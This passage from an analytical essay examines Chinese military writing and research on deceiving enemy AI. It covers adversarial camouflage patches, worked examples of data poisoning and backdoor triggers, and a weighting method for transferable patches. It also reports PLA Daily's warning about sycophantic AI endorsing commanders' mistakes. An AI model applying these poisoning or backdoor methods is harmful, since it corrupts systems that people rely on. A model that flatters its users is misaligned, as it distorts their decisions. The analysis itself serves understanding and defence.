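Nobody on blue's side appears to look at the drone's pictures. Such a pattern would not mislead a human analyst, who might have identified the buildings correctly after the first failure. Satellites are listed among blue's forces but play no part in either account. The E-3 gives the fighters a picture of the battlefield but does not help identify the buildings.

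Chen does not list the drone's sensors or say which of them the coefficient affected. If it reduced detection by every sensor, the imagined pattern also hid the airfield from radar, which printed colours cannot do. Chen does cite a 2021 study in which researchers misled software that recognises tanks and other objects in radar images. However, according to Chen, they added the disturbance to images the radar had already produced, and an airfield's defender has no access to those images.

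Chen acknowledges very little of this, and the article has no section on limitations. Chen does note that the game tested attacks only on Find and Fix, so the claims about Target, Engage and Assess remain untested. Chen still concludes that the simulation verified a "lethal impact" on combat missions.

Chen also predicts that the threat will slow the military use of AI, and that armed forces will rely on it widely only once it is stable and robust. This weakens the game's central assumption, because a force that cautious would keep analysts and other sensors available and would not let a single AI module stop its attack. Chen expects later research to concentrate on securing one's own AI and making the enemy's less reliable.

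### A second title, and a language model as adviser

The same article also has a record with a milder title, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples in Wargames* (Chen, 2022). The author, workshop and first page are the same, but the abstract describes games instead of military operations. The kill chain becomes the OODA loop, a four-stage description of decision-making (observe, orient, decide, act), and troops failing in their combat missions become players missing the goals of a game. Neither record explains the change. The conference or the publisher may have objected to the military language, or Chen may have reconsidered it.

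Chen and Chu (2024), at another aviation-industry institute, the Aviation Industry Development Research Center of China, used the same software in *Large Language Models in Wargaming*. In their simulation, a blue stealth drone had to strike a command building, and GPT-4, then among the strongest large language models, advised the player. The researchers sent it screenshots and written updates and asked each time for the next move.

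The drone again finds a structure it cannot identify. GPT-4 advises flying on and keeping the structure under observation, much as the commander did in the earlier game. The drone identifies it as a missile site while still out of the missiles' range. GPT-4 recommends firing immediately at the edge of the danger zone and then taking evasive action. The drone destroys the building and escapes. Chen and Chu do not describe a game without GPT-4, so it is unclear how much the advice helped.

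Chen and Chu tested robustness by garbling the text they sent to GPT-4. They misspelt "target", "range" and "radar", added meaningless strings, and changed nautical miles to millimetres or metres. GPT-4 corrected the errors, partly by using its existing knowledge of the Patriot missile's range, and gave advice similar to its earlier advice. The results section reports "complete resilience", but the abstract presents the experiments as showing that language models are susceptible to misleading inputs. Chen and Chu add that weaker models might not do as well.

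The test has little bearing on camouflage, because spelling mistakes are easy to recognise, and if camouflage succeeded the model would receive a well-written but false report. If image-recognition software reported a command post as a warehouse, GPT-4 could catch the error only by comparing the report with other information, such as radio traffic from the building.

Chen and Chu also state that their work has no military purpose and is meant for civilian uses such as crisis management and education, although the task they chose is an air strike. INDSR, which is open about its military interest, built a planning assistant on an openly available language model that runs offline, citing such models' tendency to invent facts and the risk that an online service would leak military plans.

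### Simulations that measure the camouflage

Later Chinese work addresses separate parts of Chen's problem. In *Multimodal deceptive adversarial architecture for C4ISR system based on large models* (2025), Zhang Jie, Shen Chaopeng and colleagues consider the whole system an enemy uses to collect information and make decisions, rather than just the recognition of single targets. They work at the Beijing Institute of Astronautical Systems Engineering, part of the same rocket academy that the civilian-car patch came from. They propose using large models that handle several kinds of data to disrupt an enemy's decisions and guard against enemy deception. In the abstract, they claim advantages in speed, flexibility and ease of expansion, but they base these claims on analysis, which is weaker evidence than even a single wargame.

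*Evaluation Method for Dynamic Effect of Camouflage Based on Battlefield Environment Twinning* (Yang Di, Zhou Ying and Xie Zhenping, 2024) deals more directly with the missing measurement. The researchers, at the civilian Jiangnan University in Wuxi, object that existing tests judge camouflage from single still pictures, while in real reconnaissance the target moves and the viewing angle changes. They used the game engine Unity to build a three-dimensional copy of a real battlefield and put a simulated military truck in it. One model marked which pixels belonged to the truck, another tracked it as it moved, and the researchers combined the results from several viewpoints into an overall score.

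They compared only two contrasting camouflage schemes, both ordinary designs. But the method could also test an adversarial pattern and record how often the software loses the truck at each distance and angle. A wargame could use those rates in place of Chen's random coefficient.

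## PLA writing on attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power

In May 2025 *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published an article on counter-AI operations in its column 智能化战争面面观 ("Intelligentized Warfare Panorama"). Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI is central to sensing, decisions and weapons. Counter-AI operations are actions to mislead, degrade or destroy an enemy's AI in such a war. The article treats an opponent's military AI as a whole as a target, while Chen's wargame dealt with one deception at one airfield.

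Graham and Singer described the article in Defense One in November 2025. AGC Communication News' *GUERRA FUTURA. IA belliche cinesi in grado di confondere le IA nemiche* retells in Italian a South China Morning Post report on the article and adds some details. Neither account names the authors or gives their positions. According to AGC, *PLA Daily* had never before explained the terminology of attacks on an opponent's military AI models.

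### The scheme

The article divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power and argues that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to attack all three at once.

| Target | Reported methods | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Junk or corrupted data; altered radar, heat and visual signatures | Influence over what the enemy's sensors record or its engineers collect |
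| Algorithms | Crafted inputs, "logic deception", behaviour that the model has not learned | Some idea of how the model reacts |
| Computing power | Physical and cyber strikes on data centres and links; floods of noise | Weapons or network access that reach the computers, or enough transmitters and decoys |

The attacks on data include two that work at different times. Suppose an enemy's software tells tanks from trucks by a single heat reading. In its training data, the tanks average 80 and the 100 trucks average 40, so it sets the cutoff at 60, halfway between them. If a crew screens its tank's engine and lowers the reading to 55, the software immediately labels the tank a truck, although the software itself has not changed.

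Data poisoning moves the line instead. The defender fits 25 trucks with heaters so that they read 100, and the enemy adds those readings to its training data. The truck average rises to 52 and the line to 66, so an undisguised tank that reads 64 now passes as a truck. But the defender needs 25 false examples to move the line by 6, and the enemy has to collect them and retrain its software, so poisoning has to start well before the battle.

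AGC's account blurs this difference. According to AGC, the article claims that camouflaged weapons and false data on networks, both already used by foreign armies, mislead the enemy's models during training. Camouflage may do the opposite. If the enemy photographs camouflaged tanks and its analysts label them correctly, the images can be used for adversarial training, and the next version of the software will recognise such tanks better.

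Attacks on algorithms exploit how a model reaches its answers. The article uses "logic deception" to mean acting outside what the model has learned or against its logic, such as by flying drone swarms irregularly so that an enemy cannot learn their routes and formations. Defense One reports similar advice from other PLA commentators, who also urge planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions. An army could do this by setting out decoys and watching which ones draw a response. This would be a very slow way to query a black-box model, and an enemy who noticed could deliberately give false responses.

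Defense One also mentions breaking a model's "reward" signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. A reward is a score that some AI systems learn from during training. A finished model usually no longer receives one, so an attacker would need access to the training or a target that keeps learning in the field. Planning software that scores possible moves during a battle might also be vulnerable if false reports made a worthless move look promising.

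The article combines "hard" and "soft" attacks on computing power. The hard attacks are physical and cyber strikes on data centres, network facilities and, in AGC's account, their power supply. These strikes would do little against a detector that runs on the drone itself.

Soft attacks overload the system. Suppose a centre can analyse 100 pictures a minute and receives 80. If decoys and false alarms raise that to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new picture waits six minutes. Clutter within a picture would add much less to the load, because an object detector does nearly as much arithmetic on an empty field as on a full car park. The attacker has to increase the number of pictures, signals or detections, and the enemy can respond by prioritising the queue.

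The advice to attack everything at once overlooks a conflict between the methods. False data can mislead a system only while it is receiving and processing data. Jamming the links or destroying the data centre stops this and also alerts the enemy that its AI is under attack. Its commanders may then go back to human analysts, whom an adversarial pattern does not fool. An attacker might do better to leave the system running and deceive it undetected for as long as possible.

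### Where adversarial camouflage belongs

In Defense One's summary, attacks on data include altering a vehicle's signature with coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar, heat and visual profile and its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms include inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak spots.

Adversarial camouflage fits both descriptions, because it is a coating whose pattern is a crafted input. The pattern depends on a model's weak spots, so it might become obsolete when the enemy installs a new detector, as the uneven results of Lian and colleagues against 20 detectors suggest. A realistic inflatable tank doesn't have this weakness, and it should deceive most software and many people.

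Neither account of the article mentions patterns computed to fool a recognition model and printed on equipment. The camouflage research fits the scheme, but this does not show that the article was written with such patterns in mind or that the researchers were following such a plan.

Defense One cites a 2024 study by unnamed PLA researchers that lists data pollution, reversal, backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks as soft-kill techniques. Defense One does not explain "reversal". It could mean swapping the labels in training data, or working backwards from a model's answers to its training data, which would be spying rather than sabotage.

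A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker has trained into a model. For example, the attacker might add 100 pictures of tanks to a training set, each showing a small yellow square and labelled "truck". The finished model would recognise other tanks normally, so routine tests would not expose the backdoor, but it would classify any tank with a yellow square as a truck. On the battlefield the square would look like a very simple adversarial patch. However, a patch exploits a weakness that arose unintentionally in training, and its designer can develop it on a substitute model. Planting a backdoor requires access to the enemy's training data or the model itself.

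### How the idea developed

PLA authors had written about "algorithm" warfare for years before this, but they usually meant having better algorithms than the enemy. In a January 2019 *PLA Daily* essay reported by The Washington Times (2019), Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University predicted a shift from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition". Li expected the side with superior algorithms to foresee how a battle would develop and choose the best way to fight it. In the passages the newspaper quoted, Li did not propose corrupting the other side's algorithms.

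Eastwood's *A Smarter Battlefield?* (2019) found PLA theorists using a related term, 算法博弈 ("algorithm game"), at about the same time. The theorists hoped that new technology would improve soldiers' awareness of their surroundings and reduce the fog of war. Eastwood noted that most Chinese military AI research was then about hardware such as automated vehicles.

A February essay in PLA Daily (2020) presents data, algorithms and computing power together as advantages that the PLA should build for itself. Supercomputers would combine data from satellites, drones, undersea sensors and other sources into a judgement of the enemy's targets. The essay describes intelligentized combat as war with "data in the loop", in which the two sides would compete first for control of data. The 2025 article treats the same three advantages as worth destroying on the enemy's side.

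Three months after the February page, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020) set out five risks of military AI in *PLA Daily*, including an arms race and the spread of AI weapons to terrorists. Under reliability, they write that algorithms based on big data remain fragile when they meet poisoned data, and that armies normally try to break into and sabotage each other's systems. Xu and Yang present this vulnerability, which the 2025 scheme would exploit, as a danger to anyone who relies on AI, and they do not propose an attack.

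The pairing of hard and soft methods came from writing on other subjects. In PLA Daily (2021), Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong applied it to drones, recommending a combination of "soft kill" and "hard destruction" and attacks on the mother ships, nodes and links on which a swarm depends. Their example of a soft method was Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, which the public reports they cite attribute to electronic deception. They discussed jamming, blinding and luring drones, but not errors in recognition software.

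The PLA study had adopted the vocabulary of computer-security research by 2024, and the newspaper article set out its scheme a year later. This order suggests that the earlier texts may have influenced the later ones, but there are too few texts to establish that. Every element of the scheme had been familiar for years in the international literature on AI security. The 2025 article mainly combined them and assigned each a role in a military operation.

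### Texts from 2026

The theme continued to appear in 2026, often in articles on other subjects. On 1 January, *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, republished a military article about AI in electronic warfare, which Chinascope summarises in *People's Daily: AI Revolutionizes Electronic Warfare*. Older systems compare a radar signal with a stored list of known threats and may need hours to analyse a new one, while AI could do so in seconds. AI could also generate realistic false targets that mislead an enemy's radar, communications and guidance at the same time, so that the enemy wastes ammunition on them.

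The same article recommends defences against AI-powered electronic warfare, including changing frequencies often, keeping spare communication links and using mobile monitoring stations. It states that such systems are moving from experiment to deployment, but Chinascope's summary names no unit or equipment to support this.

In another article, Pei and Shi (2026) of the National Defense University discuss how drone warfare may develop in 2026. They expect "algorithm confrontation" (算法对抗) to become more important as intelligent drones and counter-drone systems develop in response to each other. Their examples are a Swedish soldier who controls about a hundred drones, the algorithms of a European swarm project, and an American interceptor that uses AI to recognise its targets. These examples illustrate competition between systems rather than one side corrupting the other's model.

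The Ministry of State Security, a civilian ministry, gave the most concrete Chinese account of poisoning that year, describing it as a threat to China. In a post that udn reported in *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*, it warned that small amounts of mass-produced false content can become a language model's "standard answer". It also described backdoors that attackers insert by retraining a model, adding a plug-in or tampering with its interface. The model then works normally until a particular keyword appears. The ministry worried about fake product reviews, bad medical advice and hostile foreign propaganda, and it told AI operators to check where their training text comes from.

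### The same weaknesses at home

*PLA Daily* publishes warnings about the PLA's own AI as well as ideas for attacking an enemy's. In April 2025, a month before the counter-AI scheme, it warned that commanders could become dependent on the technology and amplify biases in the training data. According to Defense One, the proposed remedy is for instructors to add deception to simulations and watch whether officers notice bad advice and override it. Later commentary suggested that instructors also have the officers explain why.

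Such training is difficult because an officer who always overrides the software would pass every test that uses bad advice but lose the benefit of good advice. The exercises therefore need to mix good and bad advice in proportions the officers cannot guess.

The fullest survey of these worries is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, by four RAND researchers (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026). It covers more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025, as well as press reports and officers' public statements. Most of this writing is about using AI to speed up the PLA's own kill chain and logistics. The survey was designed to study how the PLA adopts AI, so it does not measure how much PLA authors write about attacking an enemy's AI.

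The weaknesses PLA authors have found in their own side's AI closely match the scheme for attacking an enemy's. On data, they complain that real combat data are scarce and poorly integrated, especially for underwater and air combat, and fear that an enemy will use fake signals, maps and videos. On algorithms, they worry about backdoors, malicious code and AI systems that invent facts. On computing power, two professors at the PLA Army Engineering University warn of attacks on computing centres and power plants. Researchers at the PLA Army Research Institute have developed a way to rate how vulnerable the PLA's various AI systems are.

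A shortage of real data also makes poisoning easier. In the case of the heated trucks, 25 false examples moved the line by 6 because there were only 100 genuine ones. With 1,000 genuine trucks, the same 25 would have moved it by less than 1. PLA researchers propose to fill the gaps with simulated data, which would be harder for an enemy to poison from outside. But simulated data reproduce any wrong assumptions their designers make about the enemy.

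People can also introduce errors. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues cite PLA authors who fear "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the AI selects and misses other explanations.

In June 2026 *PLA Daily* called a related problem, AI that flatters its users, a "severe threat", Liu Zhen reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. Developers train chat models partly on people's reactions to the models' answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained this way may endorse a plain mistake. The newspaper warned that in military use such a model could confirm a choice the commander had already made, distort the assessment and leave out alternatives.

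Flattery is a problem in language models that advise military staffs, since an object detector has no information about what its user hopes to find. It could still make camouflage more effective. Suppose a commander expects an attack in the north, and decoys there produce a few doubtful detections. A flattering model might treat them as confirmation, and the enemy would need far fewer decoys than it would to convince a sceptic. *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an American opinion article in C4ISRNET, had already recommended something similar. It includes the biases of an adversary's leaders among the weaknesses that US forces should exploit to degrade its AI.

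Researchers in the Joint Staff of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, have also expressed doubts about AI. Colville describes their paper in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*. The researchers write of a "trust crisis", because users cannot see how AI reaches its decisions, and of resistance to AI within a traditional military system. They also expect each side to use AI to search for the other's weak points.

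### How much weight the newspaper articles can bear

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues call *PLA Daily* a primary means of communicating with the whole force. During the period they studied, it printed one or two articles a month on AI and the kill chain. The articles' writers came from an air-defence brigade, a provincial military district, military universities and the Academy of Military Science, and other state media often reprinted the articles. An idea that appears in the newspaper is therefore acceptable to argue in public and will reach many officers.

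Some of these articles are instructional. Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) appeared in *People's Navy*, the PLA Navy's newspaper, in a series meant to explain intelligentized warfare to naval personnel. Zhang warns against both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do everything.

None of this makes an article an order or doctrine, meaning a way of fighting that an armed force has formally adopted. Many of these essays appear on a page called the Military Forum (军事论坛), where one heading translates as "contending views". The page's contents vary greatly in quality. Beside the 2021 essay on drones, another author, Hu Jianxin, writes of weather weapons that can cause earthquakes and tsunamis. In the 2019 essay, Li Minghai claims that robots in large groups may release more power than a nuclear explosion. Editors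 who print such claims evidently do not require proof that a weapon exists.

Other writers are more careful. In 2020, on the same page as Xu and Yang's warning, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang argued that war simulations are unsuitable for predicting results, because chance can make even the average of many runs differ widely from what happens. Their objection applies to Chen's two games.

Foreign reports often drop these distinctions. The Washington Times presented Li's signed essay as an outline of how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI. Defense One writes that the PLA "defines the adversary's AI as a target set", which attributes one article's argument to the entire PLA. RAND was more cautious in comments that AGC quotes. It considered the methods in the May 2025 article probably theory and proposals rather than operational doctrine, because the Chinese and American armed forces were both at an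 early stage of adopting AI.

American and Taiwanese authors publish much the same ideas. The C4ISRNET article appeared two months before the Chinese one and proposes polluting language models, finding design flaws and damaging computer hardware with radio-frequency weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of adversaries' AI. In 2026 an article in the Taiwanese navy's academic journal recommended data pollution and decoys against the AI that the PLA uses in wargames. Articles in *PLA Daily* are no more proof of a Chinese programme than the American articles are of an American one.

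The comparison is weaker for C4ISRNET, a trade publication, than for the Lieber Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point. The editors of *PLA Daily* answer to the military leadership, so its choice of subjects is better evidence of official interest than an opinion article in the American trade press. The leadership can also use that control to publish articles for their effect on readers. Colville notes that the Joint Staff paper's open publication could be deliberate signalling or misdirection. An article about poisoning enemy AI might likewise make American officers trust their own systems less, whether or not anyone in China can do it.

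The RAND review gives some idea of the gap between PLA writing on AI and actual practice. It found reports on AI in logistics from units in several regions. But it found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of faster combat decisions and cooperation between many AI systems, and no evidence of concrete use. The review also cites a state television programme from January 2026, six months after the period it covered, in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. The test suggests that the gap can begin to close quickly, although a televised test by university researchers is still a long way from a capability that ordinary units have.

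## Exercises, products and tenders: what has left the laboratory

The PLA trains with decoys, false signals and camouflage nets, and Chinese companies advertise all three. Evidence that the PLA uses patterns computed to fool a recognition model is much harder to find. Both kinds of deception can mislead AI, but decoys, false signals and nets also work on people. A useful test for each exercise or product is therefore whether it would work just as well if a human analyst examined the images.

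### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

The PLA practises manoeuvres and live fire with heavy brigades at Zhurihe, a training ground in Inner Mongolia, according to T2COM G-2 (2026), a US Army intelligence staff. Defense One describes a night exercise there in which Blue Force, which plays the enemy, shelled what seemed to be Red Force's artillery. Smoke rose from the batteries, and the attack appeared to have succeeded. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units.

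Red's commander said afterwards that he had set out decoy guns and what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue fired at them, which gave away its positions. An army can locate a gun that fires, for example by using radar to trace the shell's path back to the gun.

The role of AI in this exercise is uncertain. Defense One writes that the ruse tricked Blue's "AI-assisted targeting", but that phrase is the American outlet's own, and it quotes the commander only as saying "professional stand-ins". The article gives no date for the exercise and names no Chinese report, so readers cannot check whether the original account mentioned AI.

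The ruse doesn't require an opponent with AI. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes a US Army exercise in which a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division did much the same, combining inflatable guns with radio transmitters that sent false signals. Its opponents attacked the decoys and revealed their own positions.

AI might still make such decoys more effective by leaving analysts less time to check targets. Suppose Red has 10 real guns and 20 decoys, and Blue's sensors cannot distinguish them. If Blue fires at everything its software reports, two thirds of its targets are decoys. If analysts first examine each report and rule out 15 decoys, the share falls to one third. But some of the real guns may have moved by then. Avoiding that delay is a main reason for using AI.

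### Crews that have to see through deception

Some of the other Chinese examples involve recognising an enemy's decoys. In August 2023, according to Defense One, an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and the pilots had to tell them apart. The drills train human pilots to protect the PLA's own reconnaissance from deception.

Chinese state television reported that month on a drone regiment in the Western Theater Command, which may be the same one. According to an account of the report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, crews had to find, identify and attack several targets in one flight of a GJ-2 armed drone controlled from far away. The regiment also trained with army rocket units, special forces and manned aircraft. Global Times mentions neither decoys nor AI. Kadidal's *PLAAF developing new combat methods for UAVs* dates the broadcast to 12 August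 and also focuses on remote control and cooperation with other forces. If this was the regiment Defense One means, the false targets were probably a small part of its training that year.

Defense One also cites a 2024 study on how unmanned underwater vehicles can detect and ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. Other studies describe defence against low-flying aircraft as a contest between decoys, false signatures and AI-aided recognition. These studies involve AI, but in Defense One's examples the PLA's own systems have to resist the deception.

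A PLA Daily story (2021) describes in more concrete terms how a unit tests its camouflage. Zhao Zhi, a squad leader in an army brigade of the Northern Theater Command, was confident that his crew could hide its gun with a frame that a sergeant in the brigade had designed about four years earlier for camouflaging guns quickly. The frame had worked well in a large exercise and in later assessments, but this time the crew failed.

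Zhao went to argue with the assessors and saw their aerial photographs on the table. Earlier drones had taken only ordinary pictures, but this one had also used an infrared camera, which showed the gun's engine under the net. The crew experimented for the next month, found a solution and passed the test.

The newspaper does not mention recognition software, and none was needed to find the gun. A printed pattern computed only for ordinary cameras would probably have failed in the same way. The newspaper asks how long the brigade would have kept relying on the frame if the assessors had not changed the test. The brigade had only just begun to check its camouflage in infrared, so it was presumably a long way from checking it against an object detector. However, the case is more than five years old and concerns a single brigade.

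### What Chinese companies sell

Defense One names several Chinese companies that sell what it calls counter-AI products. The table shows the main products it lists and what each would have to deceive.

| Company | Goods | What they have to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Huaqin Technology | Multispectral camouflage | Ordinary cameras, infrared cameras and radar |
| Yangzhou Spark | Nets, suits, coatings, smoke generators, radar reflectors, signature simulators | Several kinds of sensor |
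| JX Gauss | Full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts | Anyone or anything that looks for the vehicle |
| Chengdu M&S Electronics | Generators of false targets, radar decoy rounds, simulators of enemy signals | Radar and radio receivers |
| RealAI | RealSafe, software that builds test cases to fool AI models | The model under test |

Multispectral camouflage makes an object harder to detect in several parts of the spectrum at once. A signature simulator produces the heat, radar echo or radio signals of an object that isn't there. Neither depends on the weaknesses of a particular recognition model.

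Radar-absorbing material is a good example, because its effect follows from physics. The greatest distance $R$ at which a given radar can detect an object depends on $\sigma$, the strength of the object's echo:

$$R \propto \sigma^{1/4}$$

If a coating removes 90% of a vehicle's radar echo, the radar's detection range falls to $0.1^{1/4}$, or 56%, of its former value, for example from 100 kilometres to 56. The weaker echo makes the vehicle harder for both human operators and software to detect.

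Such goods are also easier to buy than an adversarial pattern would be. An army can specify how much a net must reduce heat and radar echoes, then put it over a vehicle and measure the result. An adversarial pattern's effect depends on the enemy's detector, and a supplier could hardly guarantee performance against software that neither it nor the army has seen.

RealSafe, which RealAI markets as a defensive product, comes closest to the laboratory work because it automatically generates inputs designed to fool a model and tests how well the model resists them. Tencent Cloud and Qi'anxin sell tools that monitor the inputs and outputs of large AI models to block malicious instructions and data leaks. None of the goods on Defense One's list is a printed pattern computed to fool a detector.

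### What the PLA asks companies to build

Tenders are better evidence of demand than company catalogues. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected the documents with keywords and a language model, then read a large part of the collection themselves. CSET, where they work, also compiled the survey of PLA technology contests.

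They describe no tender for adversarial patterns, camouflage nets or physical decoys, and none for protecting target-recognition models against such patterns. Most of the targeting requests concern finding, fixing and tracking targets. The PLA asked for software that recognises objects in satellite, radar and video images, removes background clutter, and helps missiles distinguish targets from their surroundings. One request sought to defeat camouflage through better "target recognition and de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel".

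A few other requests involve deception or protection against it:

- One asked for face recognition with "anti-spoofing features", and another for "liveness" detection, which checks that a camera is looking at a living person rather than, say, a photograph. Both kinds of product can protect the entrance to a base.
- One asked for a system that produces deepfakes, with a searchable library of false video, images, sound and text in at least ten languages. Another asked for four models that detect deepfakes and three datasets for testing them.
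- One sought a cyber-defence platform with "network deception", including honeypots, which are false computer systems that lure intruders so that defenders can observe them.
- Several concerned jamming, including a library of algorithms for interfering with communications and algorithms that resist an enemy's jamming.

The PLA is therefore willing to ask openly for AI that deceives people and for tools that deceive network intruders. It has also published detailed requests on subjects as sensitive as tracking satellites and offensive cyber operations, so embarrassment or routine secrecy alone would not explain why the tenders include no request for camouflage patterns. Many tenders had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign of experiments and prototypes. A trial of printed patterns would fit those limits, since it needs little more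 than a large printer, a few vehicles and a drone.

Still, the study could easily have missed such a request. It covers command, communications, cyber operations, reconnaissance and targeting, and hiding one's own vehicles does not clearly belong to any of these. Probasco and colleagues largely left requests about robots, autonomous vehicles, satellites and training for later work. An order for ordinary nets or inflatable tanks would not count as AI-related, so it would probably not be in the collection. The study also describes only a small part of the 9,000 documents individually and does not count them by subject. If nine of them concerned adversarial patterns, the published examples could still include none.

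The collection also excludes classified documents, and the PLA used these public notices partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. It has less need to reach such companies for adversarial camouflage, because researchers at its own Academy of Military Science and army universities already design the patterns. The researchers could test their designs on a military base without publishing a tender.

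### Deception in service

Reports on fielded equipment describe a wide range of physical deception. The Diplomat (2020) describes Chinese decoys that use heat to imitate a missile launch, or circulate hot water to look like a vehicle in use to an infrared sensor. Many can travel among real vehicles. The PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has its own engineering and camouflage units for such work.

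A Rocket Force brigade also has a vehicle that fires countermeasure rockets. Janes reports that it can carry 12 launchers with four rockets each, along with wind and weather sensors. The sensors may help the crew predict where the rockets' contents will drift. Janes's report on the Chinese-Pakistani naval exercise Sea Guardian 2020 describes a launcher very similar to an American one for inflatable decoys that draw missiles away from a ship.

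In an exercise called Zhejiang Golden Shield-22, troops covered oil tanks with camouflage, and The War Zone's *China Is Using Radar Reflector Balloons To Defend Critical Targets* describes radar-reflecting balloons, which can also confuse an incoming missile. Defence Blog's *China’s winter drills focus on future warfare* describes an armoured brigade in the 78th Group Army whose tanks had winter paint, nets and metal cages against small attack drones. Other products are publicly known only from advertising. The War Zone's *Chinese flying wing drones launch swarming decoys at enemy warships* describes a promotional video from AVIC, China's state aircraft manufacturer, of air-launched decoys that send out false signatures.

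The clearest case of deception in actual operations involves false data. From August 2025, a Wing Loong 2, the export name of the GJ-2, made at least 23 flights over the South China Sea while broadcasting the identification codes of other aircraft. DroneXL's *China’s Wing Loong 2 Is Spoofing Transponder Signals* (2026) lists a Belarusian cargo plane and a British Typhoon fighter among the false identities. Analysts it quotes regard the flights as a trial of deception for a war over Taiwan. Okaz, a Saudi newspaper that credits Reuters, reports that data from the tracking site Flightradar24 revealed the flights.

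The false broadcast codes would mislead any system that trusts them, including one that uses AI to combine reports from many sources. However, they do not exploit a weakness in a trained model, and a simple cross-check can expose them. The drone kept using the call sign YILO4200, which observers associate with a Chinese long-range drone, and radar would show the supposed Typhoon flying at the speed of a propeller aircraft.

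None of these reports, product descriptions or tenders mentions a computed pattern on a PLA aircraft, ship or vehicle in service. Routine use would be fairly hard to conceal, because the strongest patterns are large and brightly coloured, and a commercial satellite could photograph them on an open airfield. Printed mats or panels stored in a warehouse would be hidden, however, and an army would have good reason to keep them there until a war so that an opponent could not train its software on photographs of them.

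## Would the patterns work against fielded reconnaissance systems?

The Chinese studies tested their patterns mostly in image files or on toys and scale models, and Chen's airfield simulation assumed that the deception worked. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND studied how such attacks would work in the field for the US Department of Defense in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies, because the attacker has to know a great deal, the patterns are hard to use in practice, and cheaper and more effective ways to hide often exist.

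In the RAND team's scenario, American forces search for one valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Software analyses each source and combines the results, and people check only what it reports. The team assumed that the enemy could alter physical objects and signals but not data inside American networks, because an intruder there could do more damage in other ways than by altering a few pixels. It left out decoys for lack of time and money and because its sponsor preferred to concentrate on hiding, so its conclusion does not cover cases where the software reports tanks that aren't there.

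### The unknown model

An army will rarely have a copy of its opponent's recognition model. Zhang and colleagues at RAND measured how much this matters by attacking a simple image classifier, using pictures from CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. The classifier labelled 73% of the pictures correctly before the attacks.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy after the attack |
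|---|---|
| The model itself (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training pictures and its structure | 10% |
| Its structure only | 15% |
| Its training pictures only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the target model did only ten percentage points worse, which is evidence against the argument that attacks require a lot of knowledge. But the attacks altered every pixel of an image file, which a printed patch cannot do. The RAND team also suspected that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the original because the pictures were so uniform. Aerial detectors differ more from one another, and the patches of Lian and colleagues often transferred poorly to newer designs.

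An attacker can compute one pattern on several models at once, but a plain average of their errors tends to produce a pattern that works moderately well on all of them and very well on none. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*, address this at Wuhan University, a civilian institution. Their method gives each detector $k$ a weight $\alpha^k$ and recalculates it at every step:

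$$\alpha^k = \frac{\exp(g^k\, l^k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g^j\, l^j/\tau)}$$

$g^k$ is the share of its original confidence that the detector still has. $l^k$ compares that confidence with a running average of its recent values, and exceeds 1 when the attack is becoming less effective. The constant $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. Suppose three detectors keep 20%, 30% and 80% of their confidence, $l$ is 1 for all three, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The weights are then 0.18, 0.22 and 0.60, so the next change to the pattern mainly targets the detector that has kept the most confidence.

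Yan and colleagues used YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN to compute a pattern meant to hide people. For the physical test, they printed it 45 centimetres square, stuck it on a T-shirt, and filmed people wearing it in classrooms, in corridors and on a sports ground. The table gives average precision, where 100% means the pattern had no effect.

| Detector | Image files, equal weights | Image files, changing weights | Printed, equal weights | Printed, changing weights |
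|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.3% | 5.9% | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 15.0% | 1.9% | 33.6% | 17.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 41.4% | 15.4% | 33.6% | 16.8% |
| YOLOv3-tiny (unfamiliar) | 43.7% | 3.0% | 47.3% | 19.6% |
| YOLOv4 (unfamiliar) | 16.5% | 3.9% | 34.0% | 22.6% |
| YOLOv4-tiny (unfamiliar) | 27.1% | 6.8% | 48.2% | 35.1% |
| DETR (unfamiliar) | 38.9% | 8.9% | – | – |

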